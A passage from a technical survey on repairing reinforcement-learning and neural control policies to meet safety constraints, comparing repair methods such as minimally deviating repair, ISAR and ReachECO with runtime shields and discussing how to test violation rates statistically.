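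In the driving experiment, naive repair took 5 iterations to find a policy that needed no interventions, and the outer loop ran for another 25. The threshold ε of 0.001 was strict because J is a sum over 10 runs of about 413 steps, which allows an average change of only about 0.00000024 per step. The car always started from the same line, so successive values of J were comparable. The mountain car starts from random positions, so J can change between batches even if the policy does not. Using the same starting states in every round avoids this.

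The printed stopping rule depends only on the size of the change in J, not its direction. A sharp rise in J therefore does not end the loop, and a slight rise can end it with a worse policy. The printed algorithm also returns the policy from before the last update when the loop reaches its maximum. It is simpler and safer to store and return the policy with the lowest J among those that passed the safety test.

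### Guided policy search

The practice of alternating between trajectory optimisation and supervised learning comes from guided policy search, an earlier family of reinforcement learning methods that train a neural network on optimised trajectories.

*Exploring Deep and Recurrent Architectures for Optimal Control* (2013) describes an early version that uses differential dynamic programming, a close relative of iLQR, to construct a distribution of good trajectories instead of a single one. The network first learns to copy samples from this distribution. The algorithm then alternates between improving the network's expected reward and collecting new samples from the network's own runs. Sampling around the best trajectory provides the nearby states that the constant policy in the example lacked.

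By 2015, methods that alternated between optimising trajectories and training the network were adjusting each to fit the other. *Learning Deep Neural Network Policies with Continuous Memory States* (2015) gives compounding error as the reason for adjusting both until they match. In *Learning Deep Control Policies for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles with MPC-Guided Policy Search* (2015), the trajectory optimiser's objective includes a penalty for departing from the network's current behaviour, which favours trajectories that the network can follow.

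*Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search* (2015) describes one round of training for a real robot. The robot runs several simple controllers, each for one set of conditions. The network trains on the recorded states to match the controllers' actions, and the algorithm then improves the controllers. Finally, the algorithm raises the weight on each time step in proportion to the remaining disagreement between the network and the controllers, so steps that the network keeps getting wrong count for more and more.

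*Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) describes the supervised step as a projection. The optimiser can choose any behaviour, but the network can represent only some, so training searches for the representable behaviour nearest to the optimiser's choice. This helps explain the conflict between the two starting positions, where both trajectories were safe but the nearest straight-line policy was unsafe.

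Minimally deviating repair alternates between optimising trajectories and training the policy, as guided policy search does, but its optimiser stays close to the fixed original policy. Its objective therefore does not reward trajectories that are easy for the current network to copy. An engineer could add a guided-policy-search penalty, ½μ‖u − π_θ(x)‖², and raise μ where training keeps failing, but the trajectories would then deviate somewhat more from the original policy. Guided policy search also optimises a known task cost, which repair does not use.

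### Training on dangerous states that safe runs rarely visit

Guided policy search adds states close to good trajectories, whereas Gadipudi and colleagues deliberately add states close to a collision. Their robots train with a safety filter and then run without it.

At every update, the method runs the filter on 256 states. On average, 40% are the invented near-collision states described earlier, in which robots are within 0.6 metres of a hazard, 30% are recorded states, and 30% are recorded states with random changes to position and, for robots that control their acceleration, velocity. Training minimises the squared error between the policy's actions and the filter's, plus a penalty for breaking the filter's constraints.

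The filter accounts for every robot, but the final policy can use only what is within about 3 metres. The main baseline is CBF-RL, which trains with the same filter and adds a reward for proposing actions that already satisfy the filter. The table gives results without the filter for robots that control their acceleration and sense only their surroundings.

| Robots / obstacles | Distilled policy: episodes with a collision | Distilled policy: goals reached | CBF-RL: episodes with a collision | CBF-RL: goals reached |
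|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 4 | 0% | 100% | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 3 / 2 | 0% | 100% | 22.7% | 99.3% |
| 3 / 4 | 0% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 11.4% |

The distilled policies had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, including those with the simpler robots that set their velocity directly. Each of the six settings had 300 episodes, 100 for each of three separately trained policies. A policy with no collisions in 100 episodes has, with 95% confidence, a collision rate below about 3% in that setting.

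The baseline may not be fully tuned. Gadipudi and colleagues tried three weights for its extra reward, using one training run each, and the largest weight gave the fewest collisions, so a larger one might have done better. With three robots and four obstacles, the baseline reached at most 13% of its goals even with the filter on, so the comparison in that setting is with a policy that had not learned the task.

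Surprisingly, policies that observed the whole scene did worse than those with local sensing. With three robots and four obstacles, the whole-scene policies collided in 7.3% of episodes when controlling velocity and 8.3% when controlling acceleration. They cut into the margin where two obstacles left a narrow gap, whereas the policies with local sensing waited.

Policies trained with three robots also ran on larger teams without retraining. Teams of up to eight robots had no collisions, and with twenty robots in random positions the collision rate was 3.3%. Each robot's policy took 0.6 milliseconds per step at every team size. The filter's joint calculation time grew from 0.3 milliseconds for three robots to 16.9 for twenty.

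Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far training errors can push a robot into its safety margin. Let h be the distance to the edge of the margin and ν the speed by which the policy exceeds the filter's limit on how fast the robot may approach. For robots that set their velocity,

hₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − αΔt) hₜ − Δt νₜ

With their values, α = 3 per second and Δt = 0.05 seconds, each step keeps 85% of the previous h and subtracts at most 0.05ν. If ν never exceeds 0.1 metres per second, a robot that starts outside the 7.5-centimetre margin around an obstacle can enter it by at most 0.1/3 metres, or 3.3 centimetres. The errors do not add up indefinitely, because the policy's permitted approach speed falls as the robot gets closer.

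This needs a limit on the worst error, but training reduces the average error. The paper's bound on the probability of a collision uses the average and is loose. For one group of policies with five robots, the typical error was 0.05 metres per second, which gives a bound of about 4% per step for each obstacle. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, these bounds add up to more than 100%, so they give no useful limit. The measured collision rate was 0.7% of episodes. The bound also assumes that the training states cover those the policy will meet. For robots that control their acceleration, errors from the finite time step can use up most of the margin, so the evidence that their policies are safe comes from tests.

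The policy also flew real miniature quadrotors, in groups of three and five. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the remaining flight, two drones met in a narrow opening and the policy steered them into each other. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, so the flights did not test the policy with onboard sensors.

Gadipudi and colleagues label each invented state by using the filter to correct a simple goal-seeking controller. To use these states in repair, an engineer could apply the filter to the original policy instead. Each label would then be the safe action closest to the original policy's choice, and no reward would be needed.

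### How much of the policy to change

Emphasising safety has a drawback, and the tests must be broad enough to detect it. Gadipudi and colleagues varied the weight on the filter's actions relative to the weight on the task.

| Weight on the filter's actions | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.9% | 0% | 36.0% |
| 25 | 94.7% | 0% | 18.3% |
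| 50 | 93.4% | 0% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 93.3% | 0% | 1.3% |

An engineer who tested only with three robots would choose the lowest weight, because it reaches the most goals and appears as safe as the others. The difference in safety shows only in the more crowded scenes.

Repair similarly has to balance new corrections against old behaviour. In the three-step example, training only on the optimised trajectory gives u = 5/6 everywhere, even far from the limit, where the original u = 1 was harmless. If the engineer adds the original action at x = −3, −2 and −1 to preserve it there, a straight line fitted to all six points is u = 0.890 − 0.046x. Starting from 0, the machine then ends at 2.549, which is over the limit again. A more flexible network could fit both groups of examples, and giving the corrections more weight or a larger margin would also help.

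Mixing in old examples does not guarantee that changes stay local. Kresse and colleagues fine-tuned car-following policies on failures together with safe examples from the original policy. This changed the action in 96.9% of cases for one type of controller, with a mean change of 0.324, and in 47.8% of cases for a standard neural network, with a mean change of 0.036. Their own method, which edits the controller only in selected regions, changed the action in 8.2% of cases, also with a mean change of 0.036. The neural network was safer to begin with, so the comparison is not exact, but it shows that two methods can have the same mean change while changing different shares of actions.

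A stricter safeguard is to reject any update that breaks behaviour that already works. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, using a simulated underwater vehicle that must stay 10 to 50 metres from a pipe. They divided its starting states into 2,000 regions. A verifier proved 141 safe, and sampling found failures in 896. Their algorithm makes small random changes to the controller's parameters and keeps a change only if every sampled start from the protected regions still succeeds.

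The search repaired 730 of the 896 failing regions with or without this protection. Without it, 9 of the 141 verified regions no longer passed verification. With it, all 141 still passed, and the number of verified regions rose to 173. The nine regions lost their proof of safety but may still have been safe, although Lu and colleagues call them broken. The number of regions with a sampled failure fell by exactly 730, so sampling found no failures in the nine.

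The same test can be used with gradient training by undoing any update that fails it, but this can block progress. Lu and colleagues tried three gradient step sizes, and each made at least one protected start fail, so the gradient version repaired nothing. On their mountain-car task, the random search repaired only 23.5% of the failing regions.

Old dangerous examples are worth keeping too. *FAITH* (2026), a reinforcement learning method with a learned safety filter, retains earlier unsafe and near-unsafe experience while its policy changes. This helps prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The equivalent in repair is to keep the corrected trajectories from every round, but the outer loop as printed trains only on the latest optimised set.

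Changing fewer parameters is another way to limit the damage. If the engineer in the three-step example keeps the slope at zero and fits only the constant a to the override trajectory, the best fit is the average action, 5/6. This matches the optimal repair without any trajectory optimisation, but only by coincidence. The fixed slope does, however, prevent the policy from copying the abrupt override. In a neural network, an engineer could train only the last layer, which has 65 of the 4,417 parameters in the network described above. The layer's output is usually linear in those weights, so the fit is easy to solve. This restricts how the policy can change, but the changes can still affect every state. If the earlier layers do not distinguish the dangerous states from the safe ones, the last layer cannot either.

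Overfitting and forgetting can both occur even when training error is low. Warning signs include a policy that matches the recorded actions but drifts from them when it runs alone, large changes to actions in situations that the original policy handled well, and results that vary widely between training runs. Kresse and colleagues saw such variation when they used reinforcement learning to fine-tune five policies for 200,000 more steps. Some lost much of their reward, and none was safe in every test.

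After the repair, Zhou and colleagues removed the icy patch from their roundabout. The minimally deviating policy stayed in its lane, but the naively repaired policy still steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane. Zhou and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause. The policy's inputs were position, speed and heading, and these did not show whether there was ice when the car reached the patch. An engineer who expects both conditions should include runs without ice in the training set, so that the policy corrects only once the car starts to skid.

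## Testing whether the repair worked

During training, the safety controller corrects the policy's mistakes, so the two together can be safe even if the policy alone is not. Testing a repair therefore means checking how the new policy behaves with the safety controller switched off.

### What to measure

An engineer needs at least four measurements:

- **Violation rate:** the share of runs in which the policy breaks the safety requirement at least once.
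- **Task performance:** for example, the time taken, the distance from the middle of the lane or the reward.
- **Deviation:** how far the new policy's actions are from the original's, in the states the new policy visits.
- **Behaviour where the original was already safe:** whether the repair has damaged anything that used to work.

Any one of these measures can mislead on its own. A parked car has a violation rate of zero, and the unrepaired policy has no deviation. A small average deviation can hide a large change in a few important states.

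An engineer should measure the violation rate by checking φ(x) ≤ 0 on the states that the system actually reached. The training loop already records the number of interventions, but that number is a poor substitute because the safety controller intervenes when its dynamics model predicts a violation, and the prediction can be wrong. The controller intervenes needlessly if the model overestimates the danger, and may fail to intervene while the car slides off the road if the model overestimates grip. Runs without interventions still count as evidence, since the policy chose every action and would have done the same with the safety controller switched off.

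### The mountain car

Zhou and colleagues trained their mountain-car policy with PPO, so this experiment directly tests repair on a reinforcement learning policy. The safety requirement is a speed limit of 0.02 at the hilltop.

| Policy | Average steps to the hilltop |
|---|---|
| Original (unsafe) | 83.8 |
| Naive repair | 89.3 |
| Minimally deviating repair | 84.9 |

Naive repair added 5.5 steps and minimally deviating repair added 1.1. Some delay is unavoidable, because the original policy saved time partly by arriving too fast. Near the top, full reverse force slows the car by roughly 0.002 per step. If the original arrived at a velocity of 0.03, a safe policy could brake over the last five steps. It would fall about 0.025 behind in position and need just over one extra step to catch up. On that assumption, 84.9 steps is close to the best that any safe policy could do.

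Zhou and colleagues report that the minimally deviating policy met the requirement in every run and needed no interventions. They averaged the original policy's time over 1,000 runs but do not state how many runs they used for the repaired policies. They also do not report how much the times varied or the value of the deviation J, which their method is designed to reduce. The step counts are indirect evidence that the new policy stayed close to the old one.

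### The icy roundabout

The driving experiment used CARLA, an open simulator of urban traffic. The policy had learned by imitating a person who drove on empty roads at 8 metres per second and kept to the middle of the lane. In the roundabout with the icy patch, a car that leaves its lane has to return within five seconds. Under the unrepaired policy, the car slid out of its lane and kept driving outside it.

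| Measure | Original, no ice | Original, ice | Original with safety controller, ice | Naive repair, ice | Minimally deviating repair, ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (m/s) | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Lowest speed after first reaching 8 m/s | 7.1 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| Average distance from lane centre (m) | 0.27 | 1.7 | 0.81 | 1.1 | 0.63 |
| Steps to finish (0.03 s each) | 396 | 420 | 454 | 440 | 413 |
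| Variance of speed | 0.53 | 0.79 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.73 |
| Standard deviation of speed change per step | 0.074 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Variance of distance | 0.10 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation of distance change per step | 0.0096 | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.042 | 0.033 |

The clearest gain is in speed. With the safety controller, the car slowed to walking pace, and the naively repaired policy copied much of this braking. The minimally deviating policy kept the car at or above 5.2 metres per second, the same minimum as the unrepaired policy on ice. It finished in 12.4 seconds, compared with 13.6 for the original policy with the safety controller.

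The evidence for smoother steering is weaker. The minimally deviating policy stayed closer to the middle of the lane on average, but it scored the same as the original policy with the safety controller on both measures of sideways smoothness. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm the sketch in which repair turns a weaving path into a smooth one. It does show steadier speed, and better results than naive repair on every measure.

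The minimally deviating policy's average distance of 0.63 metres also needs careful interpretation, because the variance of 1.0 gives a standard deviation of 1 metre, which is larger than the average. Since distance cannot be negative, the car must have spent most of the run near the middle and a short time far from it, as one would expect if it slid out on the ice and came back.

The safety requirement concerns how long the car stays outside its lane, which none of the eight measures captures directly. The evidence that the repaired policies met it consists of plotted paths and the absence of interventions.

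When Zhou and colleagues removed the ice, the naively repaired policy crossed the inner edge of the lane, but so briefly that it apparently still met the five-second requirement. Counting only violations would not have distinguished it from the minimally deviating policy, although the naively repaired policy drove worse on a dry road than before its repair. Zhou and colleagues show this result only as plotted paths. If they had repeated the table's measurements without ice, readers could have compared both repaired policies with the original policy's average distance of 0.27 metres.

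The evidence for the method is narrow because it was tested on only two tasks. The driving task had one icy patch in one roundabout, with fixed starting and finishing lines. The repaired policies were trained and tested on the same patch, so the experiment doesn't show how they would handle ice that was ten metres further on or only half as slippery. The results have no error bars, and neither experiment includes a constrained-learning baseline. The driving policy came from imitation learning, so the mountain car is the only test on a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

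### How much a clean test shows

Suppose a policy breaks the requirement with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest violation rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a violation | Highest compatible violation rate |
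|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

For more than a few dozen runs, the limit is close to 3/n, where n is the number of runs. It is an upper bound on the violation rate, not an estimate of it. Twenty clean runs cannot rule out a 14% failure rate, but they are not evidence for it.

If Zhou and colleagues tested their repaired policies only on the training batches, with no violations in 20 mountain-car runs and 10 roundabout runs, the true violation rates could still be almost 14% and 26%, the upper limits at 95% confidence. If the repaired mountain-car policy also had no violations in 1,000 runs, its upper limit would be 0.3%.

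An engineer should choose the number of runs in advance. A test of 299 runs shows that the violation rate is below 1% only if it finds no violations. A test planned to allow for one violation needs 473 runs to show the same thing.

The batch that ends the training loop should not count as part of the test, because the loop repeats until it produces a clean batch, one in which no run needs an intervention. Suppose that every policy it produces needs an intervention in 10% of runs. A batch of 20 runs is clean with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one clean batch is 73%, even though no policy is better than the others. The final policy should instead be frozen and tested on new runs.

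The runs must also differ from one another. In the roundabout, the car always starts from the same line and the policy always gives the same action in the same state. If the simulator adds little randomness, the ten runs will be nearly identical and the 26% limit will be too optimistic. An engineer could vary the starting speed, the car's position in the lane, and the location and friction of the ice. The limit would then apply to that range of conditions, in the proportions tested.

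A falsifier does not choose its tests at random, so an unsuccessful search cannot be put into the formula above.

### Protecting what already worked

Random tests can also miss damage to behaviour that used to be safe. Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry addressed this by repairing a controller at one known counterexample while keeping it safe on a separate set of states. Their method needs a two-level lattice network architecture, which lets them split the repair into two largely separate convex optimisation problems, one for the counterexample and one for the protected states.

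The method of Lu and colleagues, whose 2023 results appear in the previous section, works with more general networks. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, compare it with other forms of repair. The method is called Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR) and has five steps:

1. Divide the starting states into small regions and run a verifier on each. Protect the regions that it proves safe.
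2. Draw 100 random starting states in each region and run the policy from all of them. Put every region with a failure on the repair list, with those closest to success first.
3. Take the first region on the list and make small random changes to the policy's parameters to improve it. Reject any change that makes a protected sample fail.
4. When all of a region's samples succeed, add it to the protected regions and take the next one.
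5. Run the verifier on every region again.

The search scores each policy by its robustness ρ, the smallest safety margin along a trajectory. For the underwater vehicle, a 30-second run that comes within 3 metres of a distance limit has ρ = 3, and one that crosses it by 0.2 metres has ρ = −0.2. The score is

average ρ in the failing region + λ × average log ρ in the protected regions

where λ sets the importance of protection and equals 1 in the 2023 experiments. The logarithm makes the search increasingly reluctant to use up a protected margin. Reducing ρ from 2 to 1 lowers the logarithm by 0.69, and so does reducing it from 0.1 to 0.05.

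Simulated annealing, the search method in step 3, accepts every change that raises the score and some that lower it, so that it does not get stuck at a poor solution. It accepts a change that lowers the score (Δ < 0) with probability exp(Δ/τ), where the "temperature" τ starts at 1 and falls by 5% after each attempt. A change that lowers the score by 0.1 has a 90% chance of being accepted at first and about a 27% chance after 50 attempts. The exponent here has the usual sign. The 2023 and 2025 papers both print it as −Δ/τ, which gives a probability above 1 and would accept every harmful change that passes the protection check.

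Lu and colleagues use a verifier that is sound but incomplete. If it proves a region safe, every starting state in that region is safe in the dynamics model. But unlike the verifiers Boetius and Leue define, it may neither prove a region safe nor find a counterexample.

This matters for the result. After the repair, the 2,000 regions for the underwater vehicle fell into three groups:

| Status after repair | Regions |
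|---|---|
| Proved safe | 173 |
| No failure in 100 samples, but no proof | 1,661 |
| At least one failure in the samples | 166 |

The guarantee covers fewer than 9% of the regions, and most of the 730 repairs rely on sampling. If 100 new random samples from a region show no failures, we can say with 95% confidence only that up to 3% of its starting states fail. The algorithm as printed draws its samples once and then optimises the policy on them, so the 3% figure may be too low.

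Protection also increased the time needed to repair the underwater vehicle's policy from 27 seconds to 1,560. The verifier took an average of 360 seconds per region, or 200 hours of processor time for one pass over all 2,000, although an engineer can check many regions in parallel. Smaller regions are easier to prove safe, but repair time can grow with the square of the number of regions. Halving the width and height of each region gives four times as many regions and can multiply the repair time by up to sixteen.

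Lu and colleagues also tested a version of minimally deviating repair. On the underwater vehicle, it kept every existing proof but repaired fewer regions than ISAR. In their mountain-car task, unlike in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the car had to reach the top within 110 steps, and some runs began well up the slope. Minimally deviating repair fixed 6.7% of the failing regions there and lost the proofs for about 90% of the regions that had them. ISAR fixed 23.5% of the failing regions (23.9% in one passage of the paper) and lost no proofs.

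Lu and colleagues' experiment was not a close replication of Zhou and colleagues' method. They generated training data by running a model-based planner from the failing starts. On the mountain car it succeeded from only 2 of 8,173, so the policy trained on 220 pairs of states and actions. They describe the method as aiming for a small change in the network's parameters, whereas Zhou and colleagues minimise the change in its actions. They also don't mention optimising the trajectories to bring them closer to the original policy. The experiment is better evidence about the training data a repair needs than about how well Zhou and colleagues' method works. A repair that learns from safe trajectories needs a source that can produce enough of them, and data drawn only from failing starts do nothing to preserve behaviour elsewhere.

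### Repair with a verifier in the loop

ISAR runs its verifier only before and after the repair, because running it after every change would take too long. ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, uses verification to decide what to change. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and assign the same action to every state in a cell, so the verifier can look up the exact action instead of approximating a neural network's output.

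The verifier calculates where the system could go from a whole set of starting states. It represents the possible states as boxes, each with a range for every variable, and moves the boxes forward one step at a time. Each new box is large enough to contain every state that the system could reach according to the model. The verifier also checks the motion between steps, so it cannot miss a collision that happens between two control decisions. The repair proceeds as follows:

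1. Move the boxes forward until the controller's action could take one of them into an unsafe state, or into a state already known to be unrecoverable.
2. Search for other actions from that box that keep all its possible successors safe.
3. If there are none, go back one step and search for a safe continuation that is one step longer.
4. Choose one action for each cell so that all the corrections work together, staying close to the original controller where possible. If the corrections conflict, go back further.
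5. Resume verification from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

The method stops when the controller passes every step up to the chosen horizon. It can also stop earlier if the boxes no longer reach any new states, in which case the controller is safe indefinitely. If it can't find a set of corrections that work together, it returns "unknown".

Boxes can cause false alarms. Suppose the braking vehicle from earlier sections could be either 4 to 5 units from the obstacle at speed 1 to 2, or 13 to 14 units away at speed 4 to 5. It can stop in time in both cases. To save work, the verifier merges boxes in the same cell. A box that covers both cases also includes a vehicle 4 units away at speed 5, which would crash. ReachECO repeats the relevant step without merging before it treats such a box as a failure.

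Kresse and colleagues prove three properties. Soundness means that if the method returns a controller, no trajectory from the chosen starting set reaches an unsafe state within the certified time. Termination means the method always stops, provided the numbers of cells, actions and steps are finite and each part of the search finishes. Most loops that retrain on counterexamples lack this guarantee. Completeness means the method finds a repair whenever the verifier could certify one, but this requires an exhaustive search of the actions. In the experiments, the search tried only selected actions to save time.

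The tests covered three simulated tasks. In the car-following task, the method certified all five controllers as safe for an unlimited time. Given only the set of collision states, and with full braking as the only correction, it took 19 seconds on average to verify and repair a controller. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so making the controllers safe did not reduce performance in this task.

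The second task was docking a spacecraft, where verification had to follow the boxes for more than 850 steps. No entry in a 2025 verification competition had certified the full starting region for this benchmark, and Kresse and colleagues used a larger region. Their method certified three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes. Before repair, the least safe of them was safe in only 75.9% of runs from the starting region. Its repair changed the action in only 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

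In the third task, a car had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 random runs, so its violation rate is at most 0.3% at 95% confidence, but the verifier found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed verification. Some of these cells were in places the random runs almost never visited. The method may have removed a rare failure there or only a false alarm, and the experiment does not show which.

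One of the docking controllers passed without any changes, but it failed in 4.4% of runs that began from a wider circle, 130 metres from the docking point. Those failures began outside the certified region, so they are consistent with the controller passing.

All three tasks have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues describe scaling to more variables as the most important remaining challenge. The method would not apply directly to the roundabout driving policy because that policy is an ordinary neural network. An engineer would first have to replace the policy with a controller that uses cells, then supply a model whose boxes allow for loss of grip, which the simple bicycle model does not.

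## Repair compared with a runtime shield

The evidence that a repaired policy is safe covers only what was tested or verified. The alternative is to leave the policy unchanged and run a shield whenever the machine is in use.

### What a shield guarantees

A shield guarantees safety one step at a time. If the system starts in a recoverable state and the shield allows only actions that lead to recoverable states, then every later state is recoverable, and therefore safe. This holds regardless of how good the policy is or whether anyone has tested the situation before.

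A shield's safety guarantee depends on three conditions. First, the dynamics model must be correct or at least conservative, because a shield that overestimates a car's grip will allow actions from which the car cannot recover. Second, a safe action must exist at every step, which is why the argument is about recoverable states and not just safe ones. Third, the shield must find that action in time.

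One design deals with the last two conditions together by always keeping a safe stopping plan in reserve. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) uses it for robot arms that work near people. Before each new movement, the shield checks that the movement followed by a full stop would be safe. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stopping plan that passed.

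In the braking example from earlier sections, such a shield allows the first acceleration because the vehicle could still brake in time afterwards. The policy's second acceleration fails the check, so the vehicle follows the braking plan it already has. The same plan would protect it if the check did not finish in time.

The guarantee still depends on assumptions. Römer and colleagues assume limits on how fast people and objects can move and accelerate, on sensor errors and delays, and on how far the arm strays from its commanded path. If someone's hand moves faster than the assumed limit, the guarantee no longer holds.

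A repaired policy does not have the shield's guarantee, even if all its training data came from shielded runs, because it only approximates the safe actions. However, tests on the real machine include its actual grip and delays, so unlike a shield's proof, their results are valid even if the dynamics model is wrong.

### Can the shield keep up?

In the driving experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the policy network took an average of 0.0003 seconds to produce an action, while the safety controller took 0.39 seconds to solve its optimisation problem. The car needs a new command every 0.03 seconds, so one solve takes as long as 13 control steps. A car moving at 8 metres per second travels about 3 metres in that time. This makes the controller too slow for a real car, though it can be used in a simulator that pauses during each solve.

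The 0.39 seconds covers only the check on the policy's proposed action. If the action is unsafe, the controller has to solve a second problem to find a substitute, so an intervention could take about twice as long.

Most steps take less time because the controller first simulates the policy and calls the solver only if the simulation predicts a violation. But simulating T steps takes at least 0.0003 × T seconds, so at most 100 steps, or three seconds of driving, fit into one control step. Simulating the full five seconds in the lane requirement takes 167 steps and at least 0.05 seconds, so even this first check would be too slow.

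Zhou and colleagues argue that repair saves computing time because a safer policy needs the solver less often. If the solver runs at 8 steps in every 100, it adds an average of 0.031 seconds per step, which is more than the time available. If repair reduces solver use to 1 step in 1,000, the average falls to 0.0004 seconds.

However, the solver still takes 0.39 seconds at the one step that needs it, which is when the car may be in danger. Repair therefore reduces the total computing time of a slow shield, but the shield is still too slow to rely on because a real-time system has to meet every deadline.

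Newer shields are much faster. Römer and colleagues' shield runs 1,000 checks per second, partly because it only has to verify a stopping plan rather than search every possible future. The shield in *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs 50 times per second on a small computer carried by a four-legged robot. Its neural network estimates whether each action is safe, and the shield moves an unsafe action towards a safe one through a fixed number of small adjustments. If that fails, a learned fallback policy takes over.

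The delay of 0.39 seconds therefore applies to one method, not to shields in general. But the faster methods have other drawbacks. A stopping plan helps only where stopping is safe, which rules out an aircraft in flight and may rule out a car on a motorway. A neural network's estimate of safety comes without a proof. Exact methods can calculate all the recoverable states in advance, but only for systems with up to about six continuous state variables, according to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025).

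### When interventions spoil the task

A shield can prevent every collision and still keep a robot from completing its task. Robot policies often learn from demonstrations that people recorded without a shield. If the shield pushes the arm aside, the arm may end up in a position that no demonstration included, where the policy's next action is unreliable. This resembles the compounding errors of imitation learning, except that the shield, rather than a mistake by the policy, causes the first deviation.

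Römer and colleagues measured the effect on diffusion policies, which produce a short sequence of actions by gradually turning random noise into a plausible movement. A simulated arm performed three standard tasks while a ball moved across the tabletop. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which the arm completed each task.

| Shield | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
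| Control barrier function | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Path-consistent, no contact while moving | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Path-consistent, gentle contact allowed | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Like the filter that Gadipudi and colleagues used, a control barrier function limits how fast the arm may approach a hazard, and it can push the arm off its planned path. Path-consistent filtering keeps the arm on that path and only slows or stops it. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm does not by itself give the policy unfamiliar inputs.

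The paper's abstract gives the advantage over control barrier functions as "up to 68 %", meaning 68 percentage points, the difference between 0.72 and 0.04.

Even the path-consistent versions score about 20 points below the unshielded policy. The results include another version, labelled "OFF", which averaged 0.70 and appears to be the same system with its safety checks disabled. If so, nearly all the loss comes from how the system turns the policy's actions into a smooth trajectory, rather than from safety interventions.

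Stopping on the path doesn't help if the obstacle never moves. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, using a real robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. An obstacle blocked the direct route in every run. The policies were vision-language-action models, and the shield used a control barrier function, so it could steer the arm around the obstacle. The next table shows the results for π0.5, one of the two models, over 20 runs per task.

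| Extra training demonstrations | Shield | Sponge task completed | Drawer task completed | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | Off | 30% | 45% | 0% |
| Direct route | On | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Varied routes, no obstacle in the way | On | 65% | 75% | 100% |
| Several routes around an obstacle | On | 75% | 90% | 100% |

With ordinary training data, the shield reduced success to one run in 20, but it did not reduce the number of safe successes, because the unshielded arm hit the obstacle every time. The other model, GR00T N1.5, completed 40% of runs in each task with the shield, compared with 35% and 70% without it.

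Huang and colleagues fixed most of the problem by changing the demonstrations rather than the shield. Every version had 50 basic demonstrations and 150 extra ones. Varying the routes exposed the policy to places where the shield might push the arm. This worked even when the people recording the demonstrations had no obstacle to avoid.

The result also points to a weakness in repair. Naive repair's data would include these unfamiliar positions, but mostly with the policy's own actions, which do not finish the task from there. Minimally deviating repair would keep the new policy close to the same poor actions. If interventions take the system to positions from which the original policy cannot finish the task, repair also needs new demonstrations.

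### Training with the shield running

These experiments added the shield only after the policies had been trained. A common reply is that a policy trained with its shield learns to work with it and so avoids interventions that hurt performance. Oh and colleagues prove a version of this claim.

Their proof treats the shield as part of the environment. The policy proposes an action u in state x, and the environment carries out π_safe(x, u). The shield must be perfect, meaning that it intervenes if and only if the proposed action could lead to an unrecoverable state. Let V*(x) be the highest expected reward that any always-safe policy can earn from x, with later rewards counting for less. The theorem states that if a policy comes within ε of the best possible result in the shielded environment, then the policy and shield together earn at least

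V*(x) − ε

from every recoverable state x, and never break the safety requirement.

A perfect shield leaves safe actions unchanged, so every safe policy earns the same reward with the shield as without it. The shield also replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so no shielded policy can earn more than the best safe policy. The best result is therefore the same in both environments.

The theorem assumes that the shield is perfect, that the shield, dynamics and reward function do not change over time, that every training run starts in a recoverable state, and that rewards are bounded. The same shield must also run after training. Oh and colleagues show that an algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this kind will also converge on the shielded one, but they do not show how quickly.

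Suppose accelerating earns 3 points but is unsafe, holding speed earns 2, and braking earns 1. The shield replaces accelerating with braking. A policy trained without the shield still proposes accelerating when the shield is added, so it brakes and earns 1. A policy trained with the shield learns that proposing to accelerate earns only 1, so it holds its speed and earns 2, the most any safe policy can.

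But if the shield replaced accelerating with holding speed, both proposals would earn a reward of 2, and the policy would have no reason to stop proposing the unsafe one. Training with a shield teaches the policy to avoid interventions only if they reduce its reward. The theorem covers the policy and shield together, so the policy alone may be dangerous. Gadipudi and colleagues saw this when they removed the filter from their robots.

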